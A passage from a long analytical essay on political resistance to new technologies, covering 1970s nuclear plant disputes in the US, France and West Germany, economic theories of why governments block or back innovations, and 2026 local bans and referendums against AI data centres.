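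In October 1987 the NRC dropped the rule that state and local governments had to take part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, New York State then tried harder to close the plant. Governor Mario Cuomo reached a deal with LILCO in May 1988 and a final one in 1989. A state agency would buy the plant for a dollar, and electricity customers would pay most of the debt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* notes that the NRC granted the operating licence six weeks after LILCO had agreed to give up the plant.

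The rule change did help the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which got its licence in 1990 even though Massachusetts, whose border was a few miles away, had refused to plan an evacuation. A local refusal could delay a finished reactor for years, but at Shoreham only a buyout stopped the plant permanently.

The county's refusal came too late to explain most of Shoreham's cost. Westfair Online reports that state regulators penalised LILCO $1.4 billion for defective construction and mismanagement. The penalty was about a quarter of the final bill.

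### France: few openings and a violent clash

After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government decided to build reactors rapidly through the state-owned utility, Électricité de France. France had no atomic energy act, only regulations and decrees, so opponents had little law to use and mostly sued over mistakes in the licensing procedure. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, reports suits against more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981. The courts dismissed or rejected nearly all the suits, and an appeals court soon reversed a rare victory for opponents.

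The best-known clash took place on 31 July 1977 at Creys-Malville, near Lyon, the site of Superphénix, a large fast breeder reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Between 40,000 and 60,000 people came to protest, although the authorities had banned demonstrations near the site. Police used tear gas and explosive grenades. One grenade killed Vital Michalon, a physics teacher, and about a hundred other people were hurt. The anti-nuclear movement lost much of its credibility and its mass support, and the government completed the reactor.

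Policing probably did little to speed up the French programme. Construction was well under way before the clash, and the courts were already rejecting opponents' challenges. The Socialists, the party closest to the protesters, were divided over nuclear power and argued mainly about who should own and profit from the industry.

Policing also failed at Plogoff, in Brittany. Residents fought riot police for weeks during a public inquiry in 1980, and the newly elected president, François Mitterrand, cancelled the plant the next year. The government cut the rest of the programme only slightly, and Kolb attributes those cuts to surplus generating capacity rather than protest.

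### West Germany: courts, state governments and police

The state government of Baden-Württemberg approved a nuclear power station in Wyhl, a wine-growing village on the Rhine. *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl* (Mossmann, 1975) called it the largest in the world. On 18 February 1975, the day after work began, about 300 people walked onto the site and stopped the machines. The Environment & Society Portal describes them as mostly middle-aged farmers and vintners. Police cleared the site a few days later, but several thousand people reoccupied it and stayed for most of the year.

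Opponents had also gone to court. In Germany a lawsuit against a permit automatically suspended work, unless the licensing authority declared that the public interest required the work to go ahead. The authority had made such a declaration for Wyhl, citing an expected electricity shortage. In March 1975 a court in Freiburg rejected this argument and cancelled the declaration. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the occupation ended after the government promised early in 1976 not to resume work until a final court ruling. In 1977 the court banned construction because of shortcomings in the design. A higher court lifted the ban in 1982, but by then the state had less need for the electricity, and it shelved the plant the following year.

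Kolb finds that German courts rejected every anti-nuclear suit while the political parties agreed on nuclear power, but gave conflicting rulings once that agreement broke down after 1975. In 1977 courts suspended work at Brokdorf, Grohnde and two other sites. The Brokdorf judges noted that politicians contradicted one another about the public interest. A 1976 law had also given judges more to decide by allowing a licence only if the builder had taken every precaution that science and technology made possible.

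The authorities also used force. In March 1977 thousands of police fought demonstrators at Grohnde. At Brokdorf, where work had resumed by early 1981, more than 10,000 police faced at least 50,000 protesters. Both plants opened in the 1980s, so the police kept the sites usable, but they did not settle the dispute. By 1986 the Social Democrats, who had led the government that promoted nuclear power in the 1970s, wanted to phase it out within ten years.

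Like Creys-Malville, West Germany's fast breeder at Kalkar drew a huge, heavily policed protest in 1977. Its builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but it needed a licence from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Koopmans and Duyvendak report in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that the state's Social Democratic government refused one after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Kalkar never operated, while Superphénix, the reactor at Creys-Malville, ran with many interruptions until the French government closed it in the late 1990s.

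### Kitschelt's comparison

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain such differences by comparing four countries on two scales. The first was how easily new groups could get their demands into policy-making, for example through several competing parties or an independent legislature. The second was how well the government could carry out its policies, which depended on central administration, control over the economy and courts that did not interfere.

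The first two rows of the table give the classification as Honda summarises it in *Political Process Approach* (1997). The delays are Kitschelt's averages for plants originally due between 1976 and 1980. The building times and reactor counts are approximate.

| | United States | West Germany | Sweden | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to policy-making | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Capacity to carry out policy | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
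| Average delay by 1984 | 86 months | 56 months | 26 months | 16 months |
| Usual building time | 5–6 years at first, 10–12 in the 1980s | 5 years at first, 6–10 in the 1980s | 5–9 years | About 6 years |
| Reactors completed | 130 | 20 large ones | 12 | 58, plus Superphénix |
| Reactors ordered or planned, then cancelled | 120 | More than 10 | 1 | A handful |

The long delays occurred in the two countries with weak capacity, although only one of them had open access. Delay therefore depended on whether opponents could obstruct a policy after the government had adopted it. Access seems to have affected opponents' methods more than delay. Kitschelt expected opponents to work through official channels in Sweden and the United States, and to turn to confrontation in France and West Germany.

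Four countries are too few to test two explanations, and Honda objects that fixed institutions cannot explain why a movement's success changes over time. The German courts, for example, changed their rulings while the constitution stayed the same. Kitschelt himself warned against overrating the courts. As of 1986, no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. German courts later revoked one permanently, for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had run only briefly.

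Kolb tested the idea on 18 countries by estimating the share of planned reactors that each had failed to build or keep. Disagreement among leading politicians was most closely linked to cancellations. Open institutions had no clear link to cancellations across all 18 countries, but there was a clear link among the 14 left when Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had never started a nuclear programme. The link in those 14 seems reasonable, because a government that has spent heavily on reactors is unlikely to abandon them willingly, so opponents have to obstruct them one by one.

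Kolb counts West Germany among the most open countries, whereas Kitschelt called it closed, mainly because they define openness differently. Kolb's measure includes federalism and judicial review, while Kitschelt treated strong courts and decentralised administration as limits on a government's capacity.

### Demand, interest rates and cost

The main objection to crediting opponents with these delays and cancellations is that nuclear power was becoming a bad investment anyway. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before 1973, fast enough to double in ten years, but less than half as fast afterwards. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, years before Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. They also cancelled many coal plants. Utilities with spare capacity had no reason to hurry, so they caused some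 of the delays deliberately.

Britain's nuclear programme fell far short of its plans even without strong opposition. Koopmans and Duyvendak compare the share of electricity that each country planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share it reached by 1988. Britain planned 43% and reached 19%, mostly because of problems within the industry. West Germany, which had mass protests and lawsuits, planned 47% and reached 34%. France planned 68% and reached 70%. Kolb criticises this measure because several governments enlarged their plans after 1974, but the British shortfall is too big to dismiss.

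France faced the same slowdown in demand and still built its reactors, which suggests that economic conditions alone did not force cancellations. But the French government was willing to build more capacity than the country needed, which private American utilities could not safely do. The French record therefore shows what a determined government could build, but not what American companies would have built if nobody had opposed them.

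Opposition and economic conditions also made each other worse. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion before interest, and the company building it borrows the money in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. The table shows what the company owes when the plant opens.

| Interest rate | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.13 billion | $1.33 billion |
| 10% | $1.29 billion | $1.78 billion |

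Doubling the building time adds about $0.2 billion at the lower interest rate. Doubling the interest rate adds about $0.15 billion to a six-year project. Doubling both adds $0.65 billion, so nearly half of that increase cannot be assigned to either cause alone.

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to divide up the cost. A 1981 German study cited by Kolb estimated that court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements raised the cost of nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, which would make them responsible for almost 60% of the cost. But the estimate does not separate the effect of opponents' lawsuits from that of safety rules that engineers might have demanded anyway. Drawing on Charles Komanoff's 1981 study of American costs, Kolb also reports that stricter standards doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled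 the design work.

A later American study found a smaller role for regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They attributed only part of the growth in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, to safety rules. But indirect expenses can also rise when regulators order changes halfway through construction, so regulation may have contributed to the rest of the increase too.

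By 1984, American nuclear plants had fallen almost six years further behind their original schedules than French plants had, and German plants more than three years further. Lawsuits and licensing disputes explain only part of these gaps. In both countries, they slowed the spread of nuclear power and probably limited how far it could expand, but falling demand would have considerably reduced the number of American reactors even if nobody had objected.

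### Nuclear policy in 2026

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and has none running in 2026. France has 57 and plans at least six more. Sweden has six and has repealed a law that limited it to ten.

The United States has been trying to weaken the licensing and court procedures that opponents used to block reactors in the 1970s. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. The same month, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to federal agencies on environmental reviews, which makes it harder for opponents to win a case like Calvert Cliffs.

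## What decides which side a government takes

The oil crisis of 1973 gave France, West Germany and the United States similar reasons to build reactors, but only the French government built nearly everything it had planned. Kitschelt traced the difference to how well each government could carry out its policies. This doesn't explain why a government backs a technology. The usual explanations are foreign pressure, fear of unrest, tax revenue, the political power of winners and losers, and the risk that work will move elsewhere. The table compares eight disputes on the conditions that are easiest to judge.

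| Dispute | What the authorities did | Pressure from abroad | Most losers had a vote | Work could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning at Troyes, 1789 | Banned the machines | English competition | No | Yes |
| English textiles, 1812 | Backed the machine owners | War with France | No | Yes |
| Threshing machines, 1830 | Ministers backed owners; some magistrates backed labourers | Little | No | No |
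| Road engines, 1865 | Restricted them | Little | Some | No |
| Motor cars, 1896 | Lifted the restrictions | French and German lead | Some | Car making could |
| British docks, 1989 | Ended the job guarantee | Rival ports on the Continent | Yes | Yes |
| French reactors, 1970s | Built them | Oil crisis | Yes | No |
| American and West German reactors, 1970s | Let opponents delay them | Oil crisis | Yes | No |

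None of these conditions explains every outcome. English weavers and farm labourers mostly had no vote, but only the labourers won over many local magistrates. Troyes faced strong English competition in 1789 and banned the machines anyway.

### Foreign rivals and fear of unrest

A country that rejects a useful machine may lose trade, or a war, to one that adopts it. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey used this idea to explain Britain's early industrialisation in *The Technology Trap* (2019). For centuries, Frey argued, European rulers tended to side with workers against machines because they feared riots more than they valued the extra output. In a well-known but possibly legendary story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the stocking frame in 1589 because it would ruin hand knitters. By the late eighteenth century, merchants and manufacturers had more influence in Parliament,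 and British rulers had come to see falling behind other countries as more dangerous than unrest at home. They stopped siding with workers, and mechanisation went ahead.

The suppression of the Luddites fits this account, but the timing of the legal changes fits less well. Spinning jennies and water-powered mills spread in the 1770s and 1780s, decades before Parliament repealed the old woollen and apprenticeship laws. Higher wages also made machines more worthwhile in Britain than in France. Rulers' support probably made mechanisation safer for employers, but it can't have been employers' only reason for wanting machines.

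Foreign danger does not always turn a government against older industries. Japan's military government of the 1930s restricted the output of cotton mills at the request of firms with older equipment. According to Comin and Hobijn, from late 1935 mills had to idle a larger share of their newest spindles than of their old ones. Britain's wartime government gave dockers a guaranteed income because it needed the ports to run reliably.

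Fear of unrest can also lead a government either to give in to rioters or to use force against them. The rulers of Troyes gave in the day after a crowd killed the mayor. British ministers in 1812 sent troops; they had barracks in the industrial districts and soldiers who obeyed orders, which Troyes lacked. The riots of 1830 drew both responses, because ministers in London could insist on property rights while magistrates in Norfolk lived near barns that rioters might burn. Mokyr notes a similar split in eighteenth-century Russia and Spain, where special interests used local authorities to undo the central government's modernising policies.

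### Losing income and losing power

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that powerful groups have much more reason to block a technology when they fear losing power than when they fear losing only income, the motive economists often assume. A group strong enough to ban a machine is probably also strong enough to tax the people who use it, and could end up richer by allowing it. But if the group lost power, it could no longer collect the tax, and it could not trust its successors to keep a promise to compensate it.

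Their model has a ruler who also owns the old industry. The ruler keeps power with probability q after blocking the new technology and with a lower or equal probability s after allowing it. Ruling brings in an income T from other taxes. The old industry earns a profit P, the new one would yield N in tax, and blocking costs C. The ruler blocks if

(q − s)T + P − sN > C

Suppose T is 100, P is 20, N is 30 and C is 5. If the ruler is certain to keep power either way, q = s = 1, so the left side is 20 − 30 = −10, and the ruler allows the technology. If allowing it cuts the chance of keeping power from 90% to 70%, the left side is 20 + 20 − 21 = 19, and the ruler blocks it. The old industry is worth 20 in both cases, so the decision changes because of the threat to the ruler's power.

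Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, then asked how a ruler's security affects this choice. They argue that moderately secure rulers are the most likely to block a technology. In the example below, the technology raises the ruler's income by 10%, and allowing it removes two-thirds of the ruler's advantage over rivals.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power after allowing | Chance after blocking | Choice |
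|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over rivals | 50% | 40% | Allow |
| Some advantage | 70% | 100% | Block |
| Very large advantage | 100% | 100% | Allow |

A ruler with strong rivals has to deliver growth or face replacement, and a very secure one can allow growth and tax it. A ruler between these extremes is safe only while nothing changes, and so has reason to block new technology. A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive for all three, because a backward country is easier to invade.

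Russia is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples. Tsar Nicholas I came to the throne in 1825 during a revolt by army officers. Historians they cite report that his government feared industry would concentrate rebellious workers in cities and railways would help them travel. In 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of railway, compared with 5,856 in Germany and 9,797 in Britain. Russian landowners lived off the labour of serfs, so they had a lot to lose from political change and little to gain from factories. Defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 convinced the next tsar, Alexander II, that backwardness was dangerous too, and he built railways and freed the serfs. Unrest in the growing industrial cities later contributed to the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears were reasonable.

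Under Nicholas, Russia opened a short railway near St Petersburg in 1837 and a line of about 650 kilometres from the city to Moscow in 1851, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one line during his reign. Nicholas ordered the Moscow line against the advice of most of his ministers. Russia was also poor, with about a third of Britain's income per head in 1870, and would probably have built fewer railways than richer countries under any ruler.

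Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations speculative. They shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson for wider research on political institutions. Its central claim, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), is that these institutions fundamentally shape the wealth of nations. Arslanov (2016) finds a systematic bias in how Acemoglu and Robinson read the cases behind that claim. Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, complains that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once". The 2006 model is open to this objection because, in it, both very secure and very insecure rulers allow new technology. Unless researchers measure a ruler's security beforehand, they can make the model fit almost any country that industrialised.

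Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains why British landowners tolerated factories. The landowners kept control of the House of Lords until the twentieth century, and many had money in trade as well as land. But the theory holds that people who lose income and have no political power cannot stop a technology, and farm labourers without votes kept threshing machines off many southern farms for years. It also fits the nuclear disputes of the 1970s poorly, because no one in them expected reactors to bring down the American or West German system of government. The theory works best for autocracies deciding whether to industrialise at all.

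### Who collects the money

A government might favour whichever technology brings in more tax, though the clearest examples involve a single department or local body with a narrow source of income. English turnpike trusts depended on tolls from horse traffic, and some charged steam carriages far more. In 1930 Japan's Ministry of Railways was drafting a law to let it take over bus and lorry services, partly to protect its trains from competition.

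These examples are compatible with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about taxing the winners. A national government can tax lorries instead of trains, but a railway ministry would lose its passengers. Tax revenue therefore matters more when the decision-makers cannot collect from the new technology. In 1861, the British Parliament overrode the turnpike trusts by setting tolls for road engines itself.

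### Who organises and who decides

Mokyr argues that workers resisted machines in Britain as they did elsewhere, and that Britain's advantage in the Industrial Revolution was a government that consistently sided with innovators. In his account, resistance is more likely to succeed when the people who lose from a new technology are concentrated in one place, have valuable skills to protect and are used to acting together. The buyers who gain from it are usually too scattered to organise.

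This fits the dockworkers well but the early nineteenth century less well. Yorkshire's croppers lost despite having one of the strongest unions in the provinces, while farm labourers did better without one. Mokyr recognises the hand-loom weavers as a different kind of exception, because they were numerous and scattered while the gains from power looms went to a few mill owners.

Businesses can organise against a technology as well. According to Mokyr, blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors in Germany formed a coalition to slow the car. This may help explain why Germany had fewer cars than Britain in 1914 even though it had no red flag act.

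In a later essay, Mokyr describes decisions about technology as a mixture of three methods, in which buyers decide through the market, an authorised body such as a parliament or court decides for everyone, or people vote. Rich buyers have more influence in the market than in a vote, where everybody counts equally, so a majority could reject something that wealthy customers want. Much of the conflict is therefore about which method to use. In 1812 the framework knitters wanted Parliament to regulate their trade because they were losing in the market.

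Mokyr worries that democracy could slow innovation for this reason, but adds that twentieth-century dictatorships generally did worse. In the disputes over docks and reactors, votes helped some losers more than others. President Biden refused to suspend the 2024 dock strike, which began five weeks before a presidential election. French opponents of nuclear power could vote too, but the main parties offered them little alternative, and the courts rejected their lawsuits.

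### Lobbying in 23 countries

Comin and Hobijn's test of lobbying covers 20 technologies in 23 countries, all of them now rich, between 1788 and 2001. The technologies include steel furnaces, telephones, cars, ships and personal computers.

In their model, the old producer pays legislators to regulate the new product. Legislators agree if the payment is worth more to them than the political cost and the risk of losing office. Even then, the regulation works only if the new product is not too much better. The new product wins immediately if

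d × (a / (a + r))^α ≥ 1

Here d is the productivity of the new technology relative to the old, a is the initial cost of making a unit of either, r is the cost that regulation adds, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly output grows as firms use more of the technology. If regulation doubles the cost and α is 0.5, d must be at least 1.41 for the new technology to spread. Regulation would therefore hold back a technology that was 20% more productive than the old one, but not one that was twice as productive.

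Comin and Hobijn therefore divided the technologies by how much they improved on what came before. The telegraph had no close rival, since it cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. Sailing ships were a close rival to the steamship, because as late as 1893 the fastest steamers were only about 20% faster than the best sailing ships. Rail freight had a close rival only in countries with canals or navigable rivers. In a second version of the test, they counted only rivals that were expensive to set up, such as railways and telegraph networks, because a few large producers can organise more easily than many small ones.

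They expected lobbying to be easier under military rule, in less democratic countries and where courts were weak. They also expected it to be easier where the legislature was independent, because its members answered to no superior. The table gives estimates from the second version of the test, which allows for income, schooling and electricity production. The middle column is the sum of the other two.

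| Institution | Effect on technologies without a close, concentrated rival | Effect on technologies with one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point on a scale up to 10 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Military government | +0.16 | −0.72 | −0.88 |
| Independence of the legislature, per grade from 0 to 3 | +0.14 | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| Effectiveness of courts, per point out of 10 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.08 |

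For most of the technologies, use is measured in logarithms, so an effect of −0.72 means about half as much use. All four differences have the expected sign and are statistically significant.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a single case. War could explain why telephones spread slowly under Japan's military government, but it would distort the comparison only if it slowed technologies with a close rival more than it slowed the others.

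Comin and Hobijn also compare railways in China with those in three other autocracies, Spain, Portugal and Japan, which they treat as having no navigable rivers. China, where boats were a good alternative, had 829 kilometres of track in 1899. Spain had reached that length 45 years earlier, Portugal 37 years earlier and Japan ten years earlier. But China is not among the 23 countries in the main study, and it was poorer than Spain or Portugal.

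Comin and Hobijn conclude that the estimated effect of lobbying equals about half of the variation in the use of technologies with an older rival (0.46 out of 0.9). That figure is probably too high. Their whole model, including income and schooling, explains only about 24% of the variation within each technology and period. Their estimate also uses the differences in the last column of the table, which can exaggerate the effect on the technologies that lobbyists opposed. Democracy made almost no difference to the use of those technologies. The gap for democracy arises mainly because democracies used less of the technologies with no older rival, which the theory does not predict.

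Some of the results are fragile. The result for courts disappeared when the calculation allowed for similarities between observations from the same country. When Comin and Hobijn looked only at changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half or more, and in the first version of the test they were no longer significant. The result for legislatures held up in both versions.

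The measures of institutions are also coarse. The study uses a single rating of each country's courts, from the early 1980s, for two centuries of data. Military governments make up only about 2% of the observations. Democracy and an independent legislature often occur together, but the model gives them opposite effects. If a country gained six points for democracy and two grades for its legislature, the two effects would almost cancel out.

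National figures cannot show local bans such as the one at Troyes. Krol's *Do Governments Impede Transportation Innovation?* applies the same theory to American cities. Electric street railways there persuaded officials to restrict jitneys, which were private cars and small buses that carried paying passengers. The railways could lobby easily because they helped to subsidise city governments. Krol's study illustrates the theory without testing it. It comes from the Mercatus Center, which argues for lighter regulation.

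The data also leave out any technology that lobbyists stopped completely, and they offer little evidence about workers. Comin and Hobijn count only one of the 20 technologies, the industrial robot, as labour-saving, and they class it as having no close rival. Their evidence concerns companies that compete with a new product, so it is more relevant to railways and canals than to Luddites or dockworkers.

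### When work can leave

Authorities risk little by protecting an old method if the work cannot move. Norfolk magistrates could recommend threshing by flail without driving farming away, because farmers could not move their wheat fields and tariffs limited competition from foreign grain until 1846. Wiltshire's magistrates took a bigger risk in 1802, because clothiers could send their cloth to Bath or Gloucestershire for finishing, and some did.

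The threat of relocation did not make Wiltshire's magistrates more willing to help the clothiers. It seems to matter more over several decades, as business leaves and the remaining workers lose bargaining power. By 1989 British ministers could abolish the dock scheme with less fear of a strike because ports outside it handled so much of the trade. Mokyr thinks free trade similarly limited resistance in Victorian Britain, since a group that kept a new method out of its own workplaces still had to compete with imports.

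### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Together, the explanations predict that a government will back a new technology when foreign rivals already use it, the technology doesn't threaten the government's power, and the work could easily move elsewhere. A government is more likely to restrict the technology when a well-organised older industry has a product almost as good, or when the officials in charge depend on that industry for income. The reform of 1896 fits the first prediction. Foreign firms were ahead, cars did not threaten anyone's hold on power, and manufacturers could build them abroad.

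Frey, and Acemoglu and Robinson, expect a foreign threat to make rulers favour new technology, but a government at war also needs its existing industries and workers to cooperate, as the British government did on the docks. Rulers may therefore favour the new technology when a threat builds up over years, but side with whoever can stop production in an immediate emergency.

They also disagree about parliaments. Frey, like Acemoglu and Robinson, argues that a strong British Parliament helped industrialisation by giving commercial interests influence and limiting the crown. Comin and Hobijn find that an independent legislature slows technologies that have a close rival. Both can be true if a strong parliament helps whichever businesses are already well organised. In 1809 those included the owners of Yorkshire's new mills, who wanted the old woollen laws repealed.

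## Stopping construction: bans on AI data centres and attempts to override them

The Trump administration wants companies to build AI data centres quickly, partly to stay ahead of China. Many of the towns and counties where companies want to build have refused permission. English ministers and magistrates were similarly divided over threshing machines in 1830, but American local officials have more power than those magistrates did, because companies usually need their permission to build. Local opposition has helped stop dozens of projects, but companies have often been able to build elsewhere.

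### Why opponents gather at data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data. The largest AI data centres can use more than a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. They cover a lot of land, and many need water for cooling.

Most uses of AI need no local permission, so an office worker who expects to lose a job when an employer buys AI software has no public hearing to attend. A data centre developer, however, usually has to get land rezoned and arrange a power supply, and often wants water and tax relief. Each of these gives opponents a possible way to block the project, although a data centre, unlike a reactor, does not need a federal operating licence.

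In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Most Democrats and most Republicans opposed data centres, but Democrats were more likely to be strongly opposed (56% compared with 39%).

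Opponents seem to object mainly to the data centres themselves and what they consume. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the rest. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

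The level of opposition depends heavily on the question. In a December 2025 survey by Ransi Clark and Alex Halsey of the California Institute of Technology, more than 60% of registered voters opposed a local AI data centre. A month later, only 28% of Americans opposed one within three miles of home, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Changes within a single poll are more informative, and they all show views growing more negative. In Politico's polling, opposition rose from 28% to 50% by October. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports an increase from 49% to 61% in the four months to July. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54% between January and August.

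Few of these people live near a data centre. In a survey reported in Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026), 8% knew that they did and another 15% thought they might. Most people were therefore giving an opinion without experience of living near one. Local votes in 2026 suggest that real proposals are at least as unpopular, even though the prospect of tax revenue might be expected to win some support.

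### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order making New York the first state to pause large data centres. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reports that on 2 December supporters were still pressing Hochul to sign it. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul signs first statewide data center moratorium in the U.S*, expected Hochul to veto the bill by the end of the year.

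The table draws mainly on the account in Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

| | Governor's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length | Until the state finishes an environmental review | One year |
| Permits affected | Discretionary permits from the state's environmental department | State permits |
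| Electricity and water charges | Agencies study how data centres should pay for the grid | Regulators must create separate rates for large data centres |

The governor's office described the pause as lasting up to one year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). But the order ties the end of the pause to the review, so a slow review could extend the pause. A governor can withdraw an executive order without asking the legislature, which makes this pause easier to end than one set by statute.

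The order has several gaps. It exempts applications that the state had already judged complete and data centres used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medicine. Towns can keep issuing their own permits. Davis Polk advised clients to consider shrinking their projects below 50 megawatts. A developer cannot get below that threshold by splitting one campus into smaller buildings, because the order counts adjoining sites together.

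Requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts. The amount blocked is smaller, because some requests were for exempt or smaller projects, and developers often apply in several places before deciding where to build.

By April 2026 at least 12 other states had moratorium bills, but none took effect before New York's order. Legislators across the country have filed more than 300 bills on data centres, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium.

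### Local votes and bans

On 7 April, Port Washington, a small city north of Milwaukee, passed the country's first anti-data-centre referendum, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to get voters' approval before it creates a tax district worth $10 million or more. Cities use these districts to support a development with the extra property tax it will bring in.

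The vote did not stop the 1.3-gigawatt data centre already under construction there for Oracle and OpenAI, and business groups challenged the new rule in court. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member who had approved a $6 billion project, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S.*

In June 86% of voters in Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, supported a permanent ban on data centres. Common Dreams reports that it was the first American city to prohibit them by ballot. The ban had no direct effect on construction because public opposition had ended the only proposed project before the vote, as The Voice of San Francisco pointed out.

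The largest group of votes came with the midterm elections on 3 November. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 votes that day and all six held earlier in the year, according to Bonatesta (2026) in Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments. Aziz Huq (2026), in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, wrote that voters in the midterms rejected data centre construction in 46 of 47 local referendums, but that is the total for the year.

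Many of the 40 votes did not reject construction. The table groups them by what they did.

| Result on 3 November | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, in some places only on large data centres | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Refusal to open particular land to data centres | 5 |
| New zoning, voter-approval or financial conditions | 5 |
| Rejection of terms for talks with a developer | 1 |
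| Advisory vote with no legal force | 9 |

So 25 of the 40 closed some land to some or all data centres, at least temporarily. Four of these were in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters refused to rezone land after residents petitioned against a proposed $6 billion data centre. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Trapnell lists five Ohio cities with outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because Ballotpedia treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

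Nearly all of the about 39,000 counties, cities and townships in the United States held no vote on data centres. Places where people were angry enough to organise one are not typical. Some campaigns failed before anyone could vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax relief. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

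Councils and county boards can also adopt bans without a popular vote. One Maryland county imposed a two-year moratorium in July 2026. No official body keeps a complete count of local bans, so the total is uncertain.

### Overriding local refusal

Trump has defended data centres in public throughout the dispute. In July 2025 he signed an order to speed up their construction. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. The order directed federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews, simplify water permits and offer federal land. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A Washington Examiner column, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), blamed the order for unchecked growth.

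Local zoning usually has little force on federal land, so building there could get around a hostile county. But most data centres stand on private land and need few federal permits. A faster federal review does not help a developer whose county refuses to rezone a field. In December 2025 Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state laws on the use of AI, but the legislation it proposed would largely leave state rules on data centre construction in place.

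The administration has also tried to accommodate opponents. In March 2026 several large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power their data centres need, so that households would not. The pledge addresses complaints about electricity bills but not those about noise, water or land. It is voluntary, like the Nottingham hosiers' agreements of 1811, but state regulators could make it binding by setting separate electricity rates for data centres.

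States have more direct power over towns and counties. In 2025 West Virginia passed a law that stops local governments from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres certified by the state. The host county keeps only 30% of the property tax from such a project, and most of the rest goes to the state. This weakens one of the main reasons a county might welcome a data centre.

Texas counties have no general zoning power. In February 2026 commissioners in Hood County, near Fort Worth, voted down a proposed moratorium after a state senator warned them that they had no authority to impose one.

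Developers can also sue. Clark and Halsey note that residents have won many disputes but that data centre operators and landowners are suing back. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre of more than a gigawatt. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled the next month, after delaying the project by a few weeks, and let it go ahead in return for payments and limits on the site. A small township may not be able to afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars at stake, even if it has a good chance of winning.

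### Threats and attacks

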